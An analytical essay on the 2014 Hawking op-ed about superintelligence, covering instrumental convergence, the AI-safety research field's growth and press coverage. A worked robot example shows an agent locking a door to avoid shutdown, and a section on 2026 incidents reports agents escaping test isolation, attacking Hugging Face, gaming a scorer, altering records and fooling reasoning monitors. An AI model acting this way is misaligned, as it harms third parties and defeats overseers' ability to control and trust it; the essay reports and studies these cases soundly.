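In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into two theses, which he developed in his book *Superintelligence* two years later. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a machine's intelligence places almost no restriction on its final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind or wise. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that machines with a wide range of final goals would have reasons to pursue the same means, including their own survival and more resources. Giving a machine a modest goal may not prevent this. A machine with the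 goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check its count, if the extra checks had no downside for it.

The argument also requires a reason to expect that people would give a machine the wrong goal. Russell gave one in February 2014, when he told GiveWell how hard it is to specify a goal. He said the only readily available model for teaching a machine to behave sensibly among people was bringing up a child, which is far from perfect.

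In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell gave the example of a household robot that has to feed some hungry children, finds the fridge empty and puts the cat in the oven. To illustrate with invented numbers how this could happen, suppose the robot earns 10 points for each of two children it feeds and loses 1 point for every ten minutes they wait.

| Plan | Wait | Score |
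|---|---|---|
| Go shopping, then cook | 80 minutes | 12 |
| Order a delivery | 50 minutes | 15 |
| Cook the cat | 40 minutes | 16 |

The robot cooks the cat because its score leaves out almost everything the family cares about, not because it is malfunctioning or hostile to cats.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a parent will notice and switch the robot off, leaving it with a score of 0. Cooking the cat is then worth only 8 points on average, so the robot orders a delivery. But if it can lock the kitchen door, cooking the cat is worth 16 points again. Supervision therefore stops a robot that can't use the lock, but not a more capable one with the same goal. The parents could add a penalty for harming the cat, but they would also have to think of the neighbours' rabbit, and a cleverer robot would find more plans they had not thought of.

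How far this applies to real machines is less certain. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a program's goals mean nothing outside the space of options it searches. That is true of ordinary chess programs, which choose among legal moves and cannot consider locking a door. The objection is less convincing for the AI agents of 2026, which can write programs and use the internet.

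Bostrom's argument also shows what is possible more clearly than what is likely. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) points out that Bostrom assumes only that somebody *could* give a superintelligence stable and overwhelming final goals. Engineers might instead build one with many competing goals, or with none that outlast the current task.

Today's AI systems have also learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they already know that families don't eat their cats. But a system that knows what people value may not act on it. Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing during a simulated business test, although it had previously called the practice unethical.

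None of this was settled in 2014, and a short article could not have settled it. But the article could have explained in two or three sentences that a machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Without that explanation, readers had little besides films to suggest why a machine might turn against people.

### Boris Katz's reply

Boris Katz, an AI researcher who worked at MIT like Tegmark and Wilczek, replied sceptically in the Washington Post in 2015. The Week quoted him as saying that people were already producing "superstupid entities that make mistakes". He argued that machines are dangerous because people give them too much power to act and the rules they follow "are not fully thought through". A machine will therefore sometimes do the wrong thing, he said, "but not because it wants to kill you".

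Russell agrees with most of this. His slides list "spontaneous malevolence" among the common misconceptions about AI and describe the danger as a machine that is incredibly good at achieving something other than what people really want. A rule that nobody has fully thought through is much the same as a badly specified goal, and both men could use the robot and the cat as an example.

The machines Katz describes do harm because they are stupid, so making them more intelligent ought to help. The flash crash is a good example, since the programs had no reason to stop anybody from repairing the damage. Russell, by contrast, is concerned with machines that are good at pursuing the wrong goals, and making them more intelligent without correcting those goals makes matters worse. In Scientific American, he writes that even a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its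 own off switch.

Katz's diagnosis suggests a remedy, which is to give machines less power. This is good advice, and Russell could accept it for any machine in use in 2015. But it works only while people decide how much power a machine has. Russell points out in his slides that a superintelligent machine would not need an army of robots to affect humanity, because an internet connection would be more than enough.

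### The AI agents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. METR (2026), which investigated the attack with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 joined the attack.

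The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some also altered the records of what they had done. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a problem that might be impossible.

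Anthropic found four incidents of its own, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with a public software library and upload a malicious program. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment accounts to buy a phone number for the registration. When this failed, it found a free email service and uploaded the program, which 15 systems installed.

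The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic reran the exercise from various points with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Mythos 5 looked for money without being told to, because money would help with its task. Omohundro's robot would want to pay for chess tutors for the same reason. The OpenAI agents' tampering with records is similar, since hiding evidence of cheating is useful for many goals. These incidents are evidence that capable systems can adopt harmful means to a harmless end without malice, as the argument missing from the op-ed predicts.

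They also fit Katz's diagnosis, since the companies had given their agents powerful tools and then failed to isolate the agents properly. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. But poor isolation is only part of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a test of its own, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

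Training can reduce this behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. Anthropic also found that more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, made the model less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence.

Thirty per cent is still a lot, and the rate may be different outside a test, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that the exercise was simulated. Anthropic also admits that it had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its tests before release. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the "reward hacks" it has seen (tricks that get a model its reward in a way its trainers did not intend), but some still occur as its models become more capable.

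One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. The attack shows that a leading company can lose track of its own agents for days, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercises or tried to evade oversight, and in both companies' cases people eventually discovered what had happened and could study it. Nobody knows whether people could do the same with a machine that planned better than they did. A year without incidents would not have shown that they could, because a method that works on today's agents may depend on people or other programs being able to follow what the agents are doing.

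Anthropic checked whether its new monitoring programs would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify it as a simulation.

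## The charge that little serious research was under way

Researchers who build monitors like these work in a field that barely existed in spring 2014. Hawking and his co-authors complained about this near the end of their article. They asked whether the experts were doing everything possible to ensure the best outcome, answered "Wrong", and wrote that "little serious research is devoted to these issues outside non-profit institutes such as" CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and FLI.

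The authors' claim is easy to defend. They allege that there was little research, not that there was none, and they introduce the four institutes with "such as", so they made no mistake in leaving out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Open Philanthropy (2013) listed alongside FHI and CSER. The word "serious" also lets them discount any work they consider too vague. It is less clear what "these issues" covers. If it includes weapons and jobs, the charge is wrong, because lawyers, diplomats and economists had already published a great deal on both. But the same sentence begins with the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so the authors presumably meant superintelligence and the control problem.

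### The message from the aliens

The op-ed introduces the charge with a story about a superior alien civilisation that announces it will arrive in a few decades. The story tests consistency, since anyone who would prepare for the aliens but not for superintelligence has to explain the difference. Uncertainty about what superintelligent machines would want doesn't explain it, because nobody would know what the aliens wanted either.

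The aliens in the analogy have promised to come, whereas nobody could promise superintelligence in 2014. That uncertainty justifies a smaller effort, but it doesn't justify making none. If astronomers thought there was a one in ten chance that the message was genuine, governments would still pay for telescopes to look for the ships. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) cites a survey in which many AI researchers gave the same 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person within ten years.

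A bigger difference is that superintelligence will arrive only if people build it, whereas nobody on Earth can turn an alien fleet around. People could build it more slowly, choose a design that is easier to control, or decide against it. The analogy leaves out these options, so a reader who took it literally would plan a defence when one of them might be wiser. It also leaves out an obstacle to them, because companies make a great deal of money by improving AI and nobody would profit from helping the aliens arrive sooner.

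AI also arrives in stages, so researchers can study a weak system before anyone builds a strong one. They could not study the aliens until the landing. The analogy is a poor guide to how people should respond to AI, although it is effective at making them ashamed of their inattention.

### The four institutes in April 2014

Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, interviewed the manager of both FHI and CSER between the two versions of the op-ed. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives staff and budget figures for both organizations. MIRI published its own figures, and FLI's appear in its tax filings.

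| Institute | Staff | Money | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 12, including 9 researchers | About £700,000 a year | Under way since 2005, on AI and many other subjects |
| MIRI | 3 full-time technical researchers, plus other staff | $1.24 million raised in 2014 | 10 technical papers and reports in 2013 |
| CSER | Part of one manager's time and some office help | £84,000 in start-up money | Not begun |
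| FLI | Volunteers only | $201,329 raised and $22,410 spent in 2014 | Not begun |

The Future of Humanity Institute was the largest, but it did not work mainly on AI. Its researchers also studied population ethics, copying brains into computers and why humans have found no evidence of aliens. More than 80 per cent of its money came from two large projects with industry and academic funders. According to Beckstead, only Bostrom and one colleague, Daniel Dewey, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The institute's reserves would have covered less than two months' spending. Even so, it produced more than 20 publications and policy reports in 2014, as well as *Superintelligence*.

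MIRI worked only on AI, but with very few people. Its *2014 review* (2015) reports that it began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher. Two more, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, joined in April, the month the op-ed first appeared. Seven of MIRI's ten technical papers and reports from 2013 were unusually short write-ups from a single workshop. MIRI depended on private donors, and its *2013 in Review* (2014) reports no grant income for 2013 apart from a Google programme.

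The research itself was mostly mathematics. In *Corrigibility*, a 2014 MIRI paper, Soares, Fallenstein and their co-authors looked for a goal that would make a machine accept being shut down without resisting it or trying to bring it about. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. This is serious research by most standards, and it directly addresses the question the op-ed raised.

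CSER had not started its research programmes. It had narrowly missed winning a large European grant and was preparing an application for £1.5 million. Its three founders, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, all had other full-time jobs. They had organised workshops and lectures and advised policymakers, which is useful but isn't research. FLI had done even less. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, lists no salaries for 2014.

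So two of the four institutes had barely begun. Funding was also small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the world spent $1.75 million in 2014 on explicit efforts to reduce the existential risk from superintelligence, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI. In January of that year, Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, over 200 times as much.

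### Why researchers stayed away

Russell had made the same charge privately in February 2014. According to GiveWell, he said there had been some speculation about the risks of powerful AI but little organised study. He knew of a panel of AI researchers that had discussed the subject a few years earlier, and of a US Air Force programme on testing autonomous systems, which he expected to focus on the next generation of aircraft and weapons. A society for researchers interested in general AI sometimes discussed risk, but only in broad terms.

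He gave several reasons for the neglect. Science-fiction writers and people on the fringe of AI, usually without strong technical credentials, had dominated the subject for years, so it did not look respectable. Experts were also defensive about their field, and abstract long-term questions would have taken time from their own projects. Russell had tried to interest them in the late 1990s with a workshop called "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that most people in the field did not care to ask what major advances in AI would lead to.

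The lack of a technical framework, which Russell considered the main obstacle, was a different sort of problem. A doctoral student needs a question that other people understand, methods for working on it and some way to tell whether she has answered it. In 2014, a student working on the control problem would have had at best the first of these. A capable researcher could therefore have agreed with the op-ed entirely and still not known how to start work on the problem. With its joke about leaving the lights on, the op-ed blames complacency, which is only part of what Russell had described to GiveWell.

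Tegmark put more of the blame on lack of interest. In *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*, a MIRI interview about his new book, he said that the scientists he knew who doubted the argument about unfriendly AI weren't interested enough to have learned it, and did not dispute any particular step. The interviewer reminded him of Bostrom's observation that humanity seemed to put much more effort into studying dung beetles than into near-term existential risks.

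The best independent support for the charge comes from Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had no connection with the op-ed. He had no reason to exaggerate the neglect, since he thought that advanced AI would probably not be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years and that computer viruses and privacy mattered more. But he agreed that there was little focused discussion of the risks, and thought it would make sense to consider them "at least a little bit" (GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014)).

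### What the article left out

The panel Russell mentioned was more favourable to research than his summary suggests. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set it up in 2008 under Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Russell told GiveWell that the panel mainly concluded that such technology was too far off to worry about. The passage GiveWell quotes in its 2015 overview records "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". It also reports a shared sense that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

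Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who sat on the panel, found its meeting interesting but recalled few concrete results. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), held nine days after the op-ed first appeared, also shows that he was less worried than Hawking and his co-authors because he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely. An assistant program he had worked on in the 2000s, some of whose developers went on to create Siri, could run for only about a week before its memories filled the disks.

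Dietterich nevertheless thought the AI community regarded safety as a legitimate subject. As an example, he cited Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, who had studied how a machine could obey something like Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being. Their paper *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) describes a program that deletes irreplaceable files when its owner tells it to free some disk space. Russell's example of the robot and the cat illustrates the same problem, but Weld and Etzioni's paper appeared twenty years earlier, at a mainstream AI conference. Dietterich explained that the difficulty is in deciding whether a rule applies, since an action may harm somebody only indirectly.

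By 2014, philosophers and computer scientists in a small field called machine ethics were also asking how a machine could make moral decisions. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had published a book on the subject, *Moral Machines*, in 2008. Most of this work dealt with machines of roughly present-day ability, such as care robots. Researchers rarely considered what would happen if a machine were cleverer than the people correcting it.

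Software verification was a much larger and more rigorous field. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009, for example, Australian researchers completed such a proof for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. Tegmark's institute later distinguished the question "Did I build the system right?" from "Did I build the right system?", a distinction GiveWell's overview repeats. Verification answers the first question. It would show that the robot maximises its score exactly as the engineers intended, even if doing so harms the cat.

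The largest guide to the literature on superintelligence was *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. They reviewed what society might do, such as regulating research, as well as ways to confine a machine from outside and ways to build safe motives into it. Their long bibliography shows that people had been thinking about the problem for decades. But many of the proposals were argued in essays, without experiments or proofs, and MIRI itself had published the survey as a technical report in 2013.

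The charge was therefore about right for superintelligence but unfair to neighbouring fields. Thousands of people worked on making software reliable, but hardly any of them were asking what to do about a machine that could outwit its operators. Still, a sentence about verification or the AAAI panel would have shown readers that AI researchers had some relevant tools and had begun to discuss the problem. It would also have made the article harder for those researchers to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders.

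### The authors' stake in the claim

The op-ed comes close to an advertisement, because it tells the public that almost nobody is working on the most important question in history and then names four non-profits that are. The authors' undisclosed ties to CSER and FLI make this look worse. There was also a looser link to FHI, as Beckstead's notes list Russell's involvement in the subject among the results of FHI's efforts to raise awareness.

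These ties are a good reason to check the charge against people who had no stake in it, and it holds up. Mitchell agreed that there was little discussion, and Dietterich said that funding agencies were less interested in safety than in making AI more capable. The ties may have had more influence on the list of institutes. CSER and FLI had produced no serious research, and the only apparent reason to list them is that the authors knew and believed in them. Naming four institutes where two would have been accurate weakened the authors' case, because it made the field look about twice as large as it was.

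### Whether research was premature

Many AI researchers accepted that hardly anyone was working on the problem and saw nothing wrong with that. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, popularised the comparison between worrying about dangerous AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison now looks like a poor forecast, but it is more persuasive as an argument that nobody can usefully solve a problem before knowing what it looks like. Anyone planning for overcrowding on Mars in 2014 would have had to guess what the settlers ate, where they lived and how many children they wanted.

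GiveWell took this objection seriously in its 2015 overview. If the largest risks were decades away, others might do the important work later, when the danger was easier to understand, making early efforts redundant. GiveWell replied that some risks might come sooner, that a mature research field takes years to build, and that much of the work would also help with nearer problems such as surveillance and unemployment.

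The point about building a field is the strongest of these. A student who started a doctorate on the control problem in 2014 would have finished in about 2019 and could have been supervising her own students a few years later. Money can't produce experienced supervisors at short notice, so if society waits until the danger is obvious, it will have to start with the people it already has.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had given another reply in 1967, which the World Economic Forum (2014) reprinted. He saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but thought it would be good for many people to think hard about the problems "before they arise". He expected AI to arrive suddenly, with researchers going from no experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine within a month.

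In *Human Compatible*, Russell answered the comparison to overpopulation on Mars by saying that AI research was more like a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what anyone would breathe. His version is fairer in one respect, because it compares AI research to a deliberate project, and companies were spending billions to build powerful AI.

The record since then partly supports each side. According to AI Impacts, MIRI's research agenda in 2014 put little emphasis on deep learning, which became the basis of today's AI systems. Its main line of work, a mathematical theory of idealised reasoners, has since faded. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post that catalogues events in the field, has only one entry for it in 2024, when MIRI turned from technical research towards policy and public communication. Ng could reasonably cite this work as an example of premature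 research.

But other early work lasted. Paul Christiano, who received one of the grants described below, was lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. AI companies later used this method to make their chatbots helpful and less likely to say harmful things. The method is imperfect, and by helping to make chatbots a commercial success, it may have sped up the race. Still, it was ready when companies needed it because a few people had started early. Nobody in 2014 could have been sure which projects would turn out like Christiano's and which like MIRI's, and at $1.75 million a year it was cheap to support both.

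### The grants of 2015

The first real test of whether money would attract researchers came within a year. After FLI's conference and open letter in January 2015, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. About 300 researchers and groups applied, requesting $105 million in total. In July, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), FLI chose 37 teams to receive about $7 million, or about 7% of the amount requested.

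GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project thought some of the rejected proposals also deserved funding, and added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) calls the competition the field's first formal request for research proposals. Dietterich had told GiveWell in April 2014 that grants would probably interest more academics in safety, though the proposals might be difficult to judge.

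He won $200,000 himself, for work on getting AI systems to detect when something is unusual. Weld received $200,000 for a project on computational ethics, Wallach $180,000 for a series of meetings, and Sotala $20,000. Other grants went to verification, autonomous weapons and the economics of automation. The programme, which grew out of the op-ed's complaint, therefore funded much of the work the op-ed had left out.

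It also funded people and groups connected with the op-ed. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a centre on AI strategy under Bostrom at Oxford. Russell received $342,727, the most for any individual project, and MIRI received about $300,000 for two projects. Russell was also one of FLI's advisers, which might suggest favouritism, but FLI used 16 reviewers and GiveWell was pleased with the selection panel's decisions. It would also have been strange to start a programme on the control problem without the best-known AI researcher working on it.

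The $105 million doesn't show that $105 million worth of safety research was waiting for support. Academics are good at describing their existing work in terms that appeal to funders, and a project on faster verification of robots might have gone ahead under another name. But even if nine in ten applicants had relabeled existing work in this way, the remaining thirty or so would have outnumbered the researchers at FHI and MIRI combined.

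Spending then grew quickly from a very low base. AI Impacts estimates it at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme. These rough figures leave out work on verification and transparency by people with other motives, and assume that each researcher at an AI company cost $300,000. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows, followed by Google DeepMind with three or four people. Holden Karnofsky still considered the problem highly neglected that year, writing in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for what is now Coefficient Giving.

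### Researchers and money since then

By 2025 the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from roughly 400 in 2022, according to the EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. Stephen McAleese reached the same total in 2025 by listing AI safety organisations and estimating how many people at each worked on safety. He estimated about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. Such a count probably misses university researchers whose work is relevant but who don't describe it as safety. The nearest equivalent for April 2014 is the twelve researchers at FHI and MIRI, several of whom spent much of their time on other things. The number of people has therefore grown roughly a hundredfold.

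Money is harder to count. The EA Crux Project puts safety funding at 0.0004 per cent of world output, or about $450 million a year. That is plausible, since 1,100 people at $150,000 to $300,000 each would cost $165 million to $330 million, before computing power. But the project also estimates that the world spends at least 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable, which would be over $4 trillion a year, far more than is actually spent on AI. One of the two figures must be badly wrong, and it is probably the ratio.

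The page also warns that the absolute gap between safety and capabilities research is widening. This may well be true, but the gap can widen even as safety's share of researchers grows. If safety researchers went from 400 to 1,100 while other AI researchers went from 40,000 to 60,000, the gap would grow by more than 19,000 people, yet safety's share would nearly double.

The best-known estimate of the share of AI research that concerns safety comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which used software to sort papers by subject. It put the share at about 2 per cent for papers published between 2017 and 2022. Its broad definition of safety included many papers on making ordinary systems more reliable or easier to interpret, so the share that deals with machines more capable than people must be considerably smaller. No estimate of this kind covers the surge of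 AI research in 2026, much of which AI systems have helped to write.

Governments have also begun to fund safety research, as Russell thought they eventually might. In October 2023 the US National Science Foundation, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, announced its first grants for safe AI systems, worth $10.9 million. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research alone, more than FLI gave out in total in 2015.

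The op-ed's charge is also out of date because most of the research now happens outside the institutes it named. FHI closed in April 2024 after years of disagreement with its faculty at Oxford. MIRI has moved towards advocacy. FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, nearly 800 times as much as in its first year, but its best-paid staff that year included two directors of policy and a director of communications. AI companies now employ many of the technical researchers and control the models that outsiders would need to study, so a reader in 2026 might worry more about who employs the researchers than about how few there are.

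## How the press covered the article

In 2014, many people learned second-hand that hardly anyone was studying the risks of AI, from reporters and bloggers who condensed the article to a few paragraphs. Almost all of this coverage came after The Independent printed the text on 1 May. Most writers treated the warning as Hawking's and left out what the article said about weapons and lost jobs, and some misreported what the four authors had warned about.

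### A quiet April

Arianna Huffington put the April version at the top of her site's front page, but few people seem to have written about it. The blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* named all four authors on 22 April. It quoted only the end of the article, from the remark about fundamental limits onwards, and so left out the passages on curing disease and banning weapons. The op-ed never mentions the *Terminator* films, in which Skynet is a computer network that tries to exterminate people. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, a one-sentence notice, also named all four and referred to "very plausible risks".

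In *But What Would the End of Humanity Mean for Me?* (The Atlantic, 2014), James Hamblin wrote that the article probably ran again because of the lack of attention. That is plausible, since Wilczek had proposed it to make the subject harder to ignore. But The Independent also had its own reason to run it, because *Transcendence* had opened in British cinemas the week before.

The response differed greatly between the two printings, although the text barely changed. The headline, publication and date all changed together, so nobody can say which mattered most. Hawking's name can't fully explain the difference, because the Huffington Post had already filed its page under his name, and the headline probably mattered too.

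"Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" is the title of an opinion piece, and news outlets rarely report that another outlet has published one. The Independent's headline made the article look like a statement by Stephen Hawking, which other outlets could report as news.

### Readers who were already worried

The liveliest discussion of the April version took place on an online forum whose members had argued about superintelligence for years. They had doubts about the article, even though they were the easiest audience to persuade.

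One member was startled to see Russell's signature. They gave little weight to the physicists, who were well outside their field, but had met Russell as a student and remembered him as thoughtful and not given to pet theories. Another called the article the biggest endorsement the cause had received so far, but regretted that Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, had not signed it and that it hadn't appeared somewhere more respectable. A third doubted that publication in the Huffington Post was a win at all, given the celebrity secrets and alarming Easter photographs around the article. Somebody replied that it was hard to find a major news site without either a paywall or headlines of that kind.

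The most serious complaint was that the article contained hardly any argument. One reader said it would not have persuaded anyone who wasn't already concerned. Another agreed that it was simply an argument from authority, but asked what else six paragraphs could offer newcomers to the subject.

An argument from authority can be good when the authority is an expert on the subject. Russell was the only one of the four who worked in AI, so the appeal to authority depended on readers knowing that he had signed.

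Other members took the aliens literally and debated whether a friendly superintelligence, built in the few decades before the landing, could bargain with the invaders by threatening to use up the solar system's energy. One reader reposted the article on several sections of Reddit under a catchier title, then regretted that the title had not emphasized the danger nearly enough. When somebody posted the May version to the forum, a member pointed out that they had already discussed almost the same text.

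### The first days of May

The Independent published its version on a Thursday. On Friday, Salon ran Andrew Leonard's response, *Stephen Hawking freaks out about artificial intelligence* (2014), which mentions none of Hawking's co-authors. On Saturday, the news agency UPI sent out a story by Danielle Haynes headlined "Stephen Hawking: Dismissing artificial intelligence would be a mistake", a fair summary of the op-ed's opening. The website Space Daily ran the same story under a more alarming headline, *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*, and misprinted the year as 2013.

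io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* appeared by Sunday 4 May, because Geeks Are Sexy (2014) credited it that day. io9, a site about science and science fiction, had named all four authors correctly. Geeks Are Sexy turned Stuart Russell into "Stuart Allen" and The Independent into The Guardian.

TheBlaze published *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) on Monday. In *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day, the blogger Alex (2014) called the article "his op-ed".

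Three more reports are undated but probably appeared in the same few days. Michael Rougeau wrote one for the technology site TechRadar (Rougeau, in *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*). Electronic Design, a trade magazine for engineers, published *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, which must have appeared after Friday because it responds to Leonard. Miles Klee rebutted the other coverage in the Daily Dot, a site about internet culture (Klee, in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*).

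io9, TechRadar and Electronic Design all called Tegmark's Future of Life Institute the "Future Life Institute" during its first burst of publicity. The mistake helps date the coverage. The Independent probably printed the name that way at first and soon corrected it, since UPI had it right on 3 May.

### What the reports kept

The table compares seven of these reports. "In passing" means that a writer mentioned a subject without giving any detail.

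| Report | Date in 2014 | Authors named in the text | Benefits | Weapons and jobs | Lack of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | 2 May | Hawking | No | No | No |
| Haynes | 3 May | All four | In passing | No | Yes |
| io9 | By 4 May | All four | In passing | No | Yes |
| TheBlaze | 5 May | Hawking and "three colleagues" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rougeau | Probably early May | All four | In passing | No | No |
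| Electronic Design | Probably early May | All four | In passing | Yes | Yes |
| Klee | Probably early May | All four | Yes | Yes | In passing |

Of the seven summaries, only those by Klee and Electronic Design included the nearer risks, which readers could most easily have checked. Six repeated at least some of the article's list of superhuman powers, such as out-manipulating leaders. This is unsurprising, since such powers make a more exciting story than a treaty on autonomous weapons. But readers of the summaries that omitted the nearer risks had no reason to connect the warning with anything governments or economists were already discussing.

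Four of the seven reports quoted the op-ed's complaint about the neglect of research. Rougeau reversed its meaning. Under the subheading "Hope remains", he wrote that Hawking named four organisations researching the problem, whereas the op-ed presented them as exceptions to a general neglect. He also wrote that machines more powerful than the brain were likely in "the coming decades", but the op-ed said only that the coming decades would probably bring much greater advances than Siri.

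In the article's last sentence, the authors asked what people can do to improve the chances "of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". TheBlaze put a shortened version in quotation marks beneath its headline that left out the benefits. It also wrote that Hawking was warning about autonomous robots, although the word "robot" doesn't appear in the op-ed.

### What the "worst mistake" was

Hawking and his co-authors warned against complacency, writing that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "and potentially our worst mistake in history". The most important change in the press coverage was to present AI itself as the mistake. io9 did this in its headline, and Leonard likewise told Salon's readers that Hawking thought developing real AI could be the worst mistake in history.

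io9's headline turns a request to take superintelligence seriously into a case against building it, which the authors did not make. They thought that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and they wanted research that would make a good outcome more likely. An AI researcher who saw only the headline could reasonably have concluded that a famous physicist wanted to stop her work, the reaction Russell had feared from his colleagues in February.

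Some of the coverage described the mistake correctly. Haynes and TheBlaze both wrote that the mistake would be to dismiss AI or its dangers, though Haynes left out the qualifier "potentially".

Klee criticised io9's headline for a different reason. He thought the word "could" deserved italics, because the article was measured and the authors weren't asking anyone to end AI research. He was right, but he didn't notice that io9 had changed what the authors called a mistake. He also overcorrected, quoting the benefits, the weapons and the jobs but leaving out self-improving machines and whether anyone could control them. He concluded that AI would probably be a double-edged sword, like most major new technologies, whereas the authors had suggested that it might be the last event in human history.

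The best-known headline is also the hardest to date. Achenbach's article, as reprinted in The Week, describes the op-ed and then quotes CNBC's headline, "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking," adding, "That got everyone's attention." He gives no date. The order of his account suggests May 2014, but the Associated Press's *Hawking* (2014), a December story about Hawking's BBC interview, had the almost identical headline "Hawking: Artificial intelligence could end mankind". Achenbach's order may be right, or he may have attached a December headline to an April article. CNBC's wording is a harsh but defensible summary of the op-ed, which did say that creating AI might be the last event in human history, though it added "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

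### How four authors became one

All ten headlines quoted here from the first reports, counting CNBC's, Alex's and both versions of the UPI story, contain Hawking's name, and none contains Russell's, Tegmark's or Wilczek's. Electronic Design came closest to crediting the others, with the word "coauthors". These ten are not a fair sample of all the coverage, because they are only the headlines that have survived and are easy to find.

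The misattribution began with The Independent, which attached a quotation to Hawking that he had not written, although it credited all four men at the foot of the page. Haynes mostly wrote "the article said", which is accurate. TheBlaze wrote "Hawking said" before sentences that all four had signed, including the complaint about research. Even the Future of Humanity Institute, which knew the people involved, credited the warning to Hawking alone in its notice. It added that he was citing the institute's work, but the op-ed only lists the institute by name and cites none of its work. The Cambridge philosophy faculty was more careful and named all four men in its notice (Moss 2014).

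Leonard wrote in Salon that runaway AI was one of the oldest ideas in science fiction, and that the warning was notable "entirely" because it came from Hawking. Hawking's name was probably why editors cared about it.

Leaving out Russell made the op-ed much easier to dismiss. Leonard thought Hawking had picked bad examples, and doubted the claim that AI rested on an "increasingly mature theoretical foundation". He argued that Google's cars owed more to cheap sensors and fast processing than to any progress towards real machine intelligence, which he thought was hardly closer than it had been twenty years earlier. A technology journalist might well have known better than a physicist writing alone, but Russell, who also signed the op-ed, had co-written the standard AI textbook and quite possibly wrote the sentence about AI's theoretical foundation.

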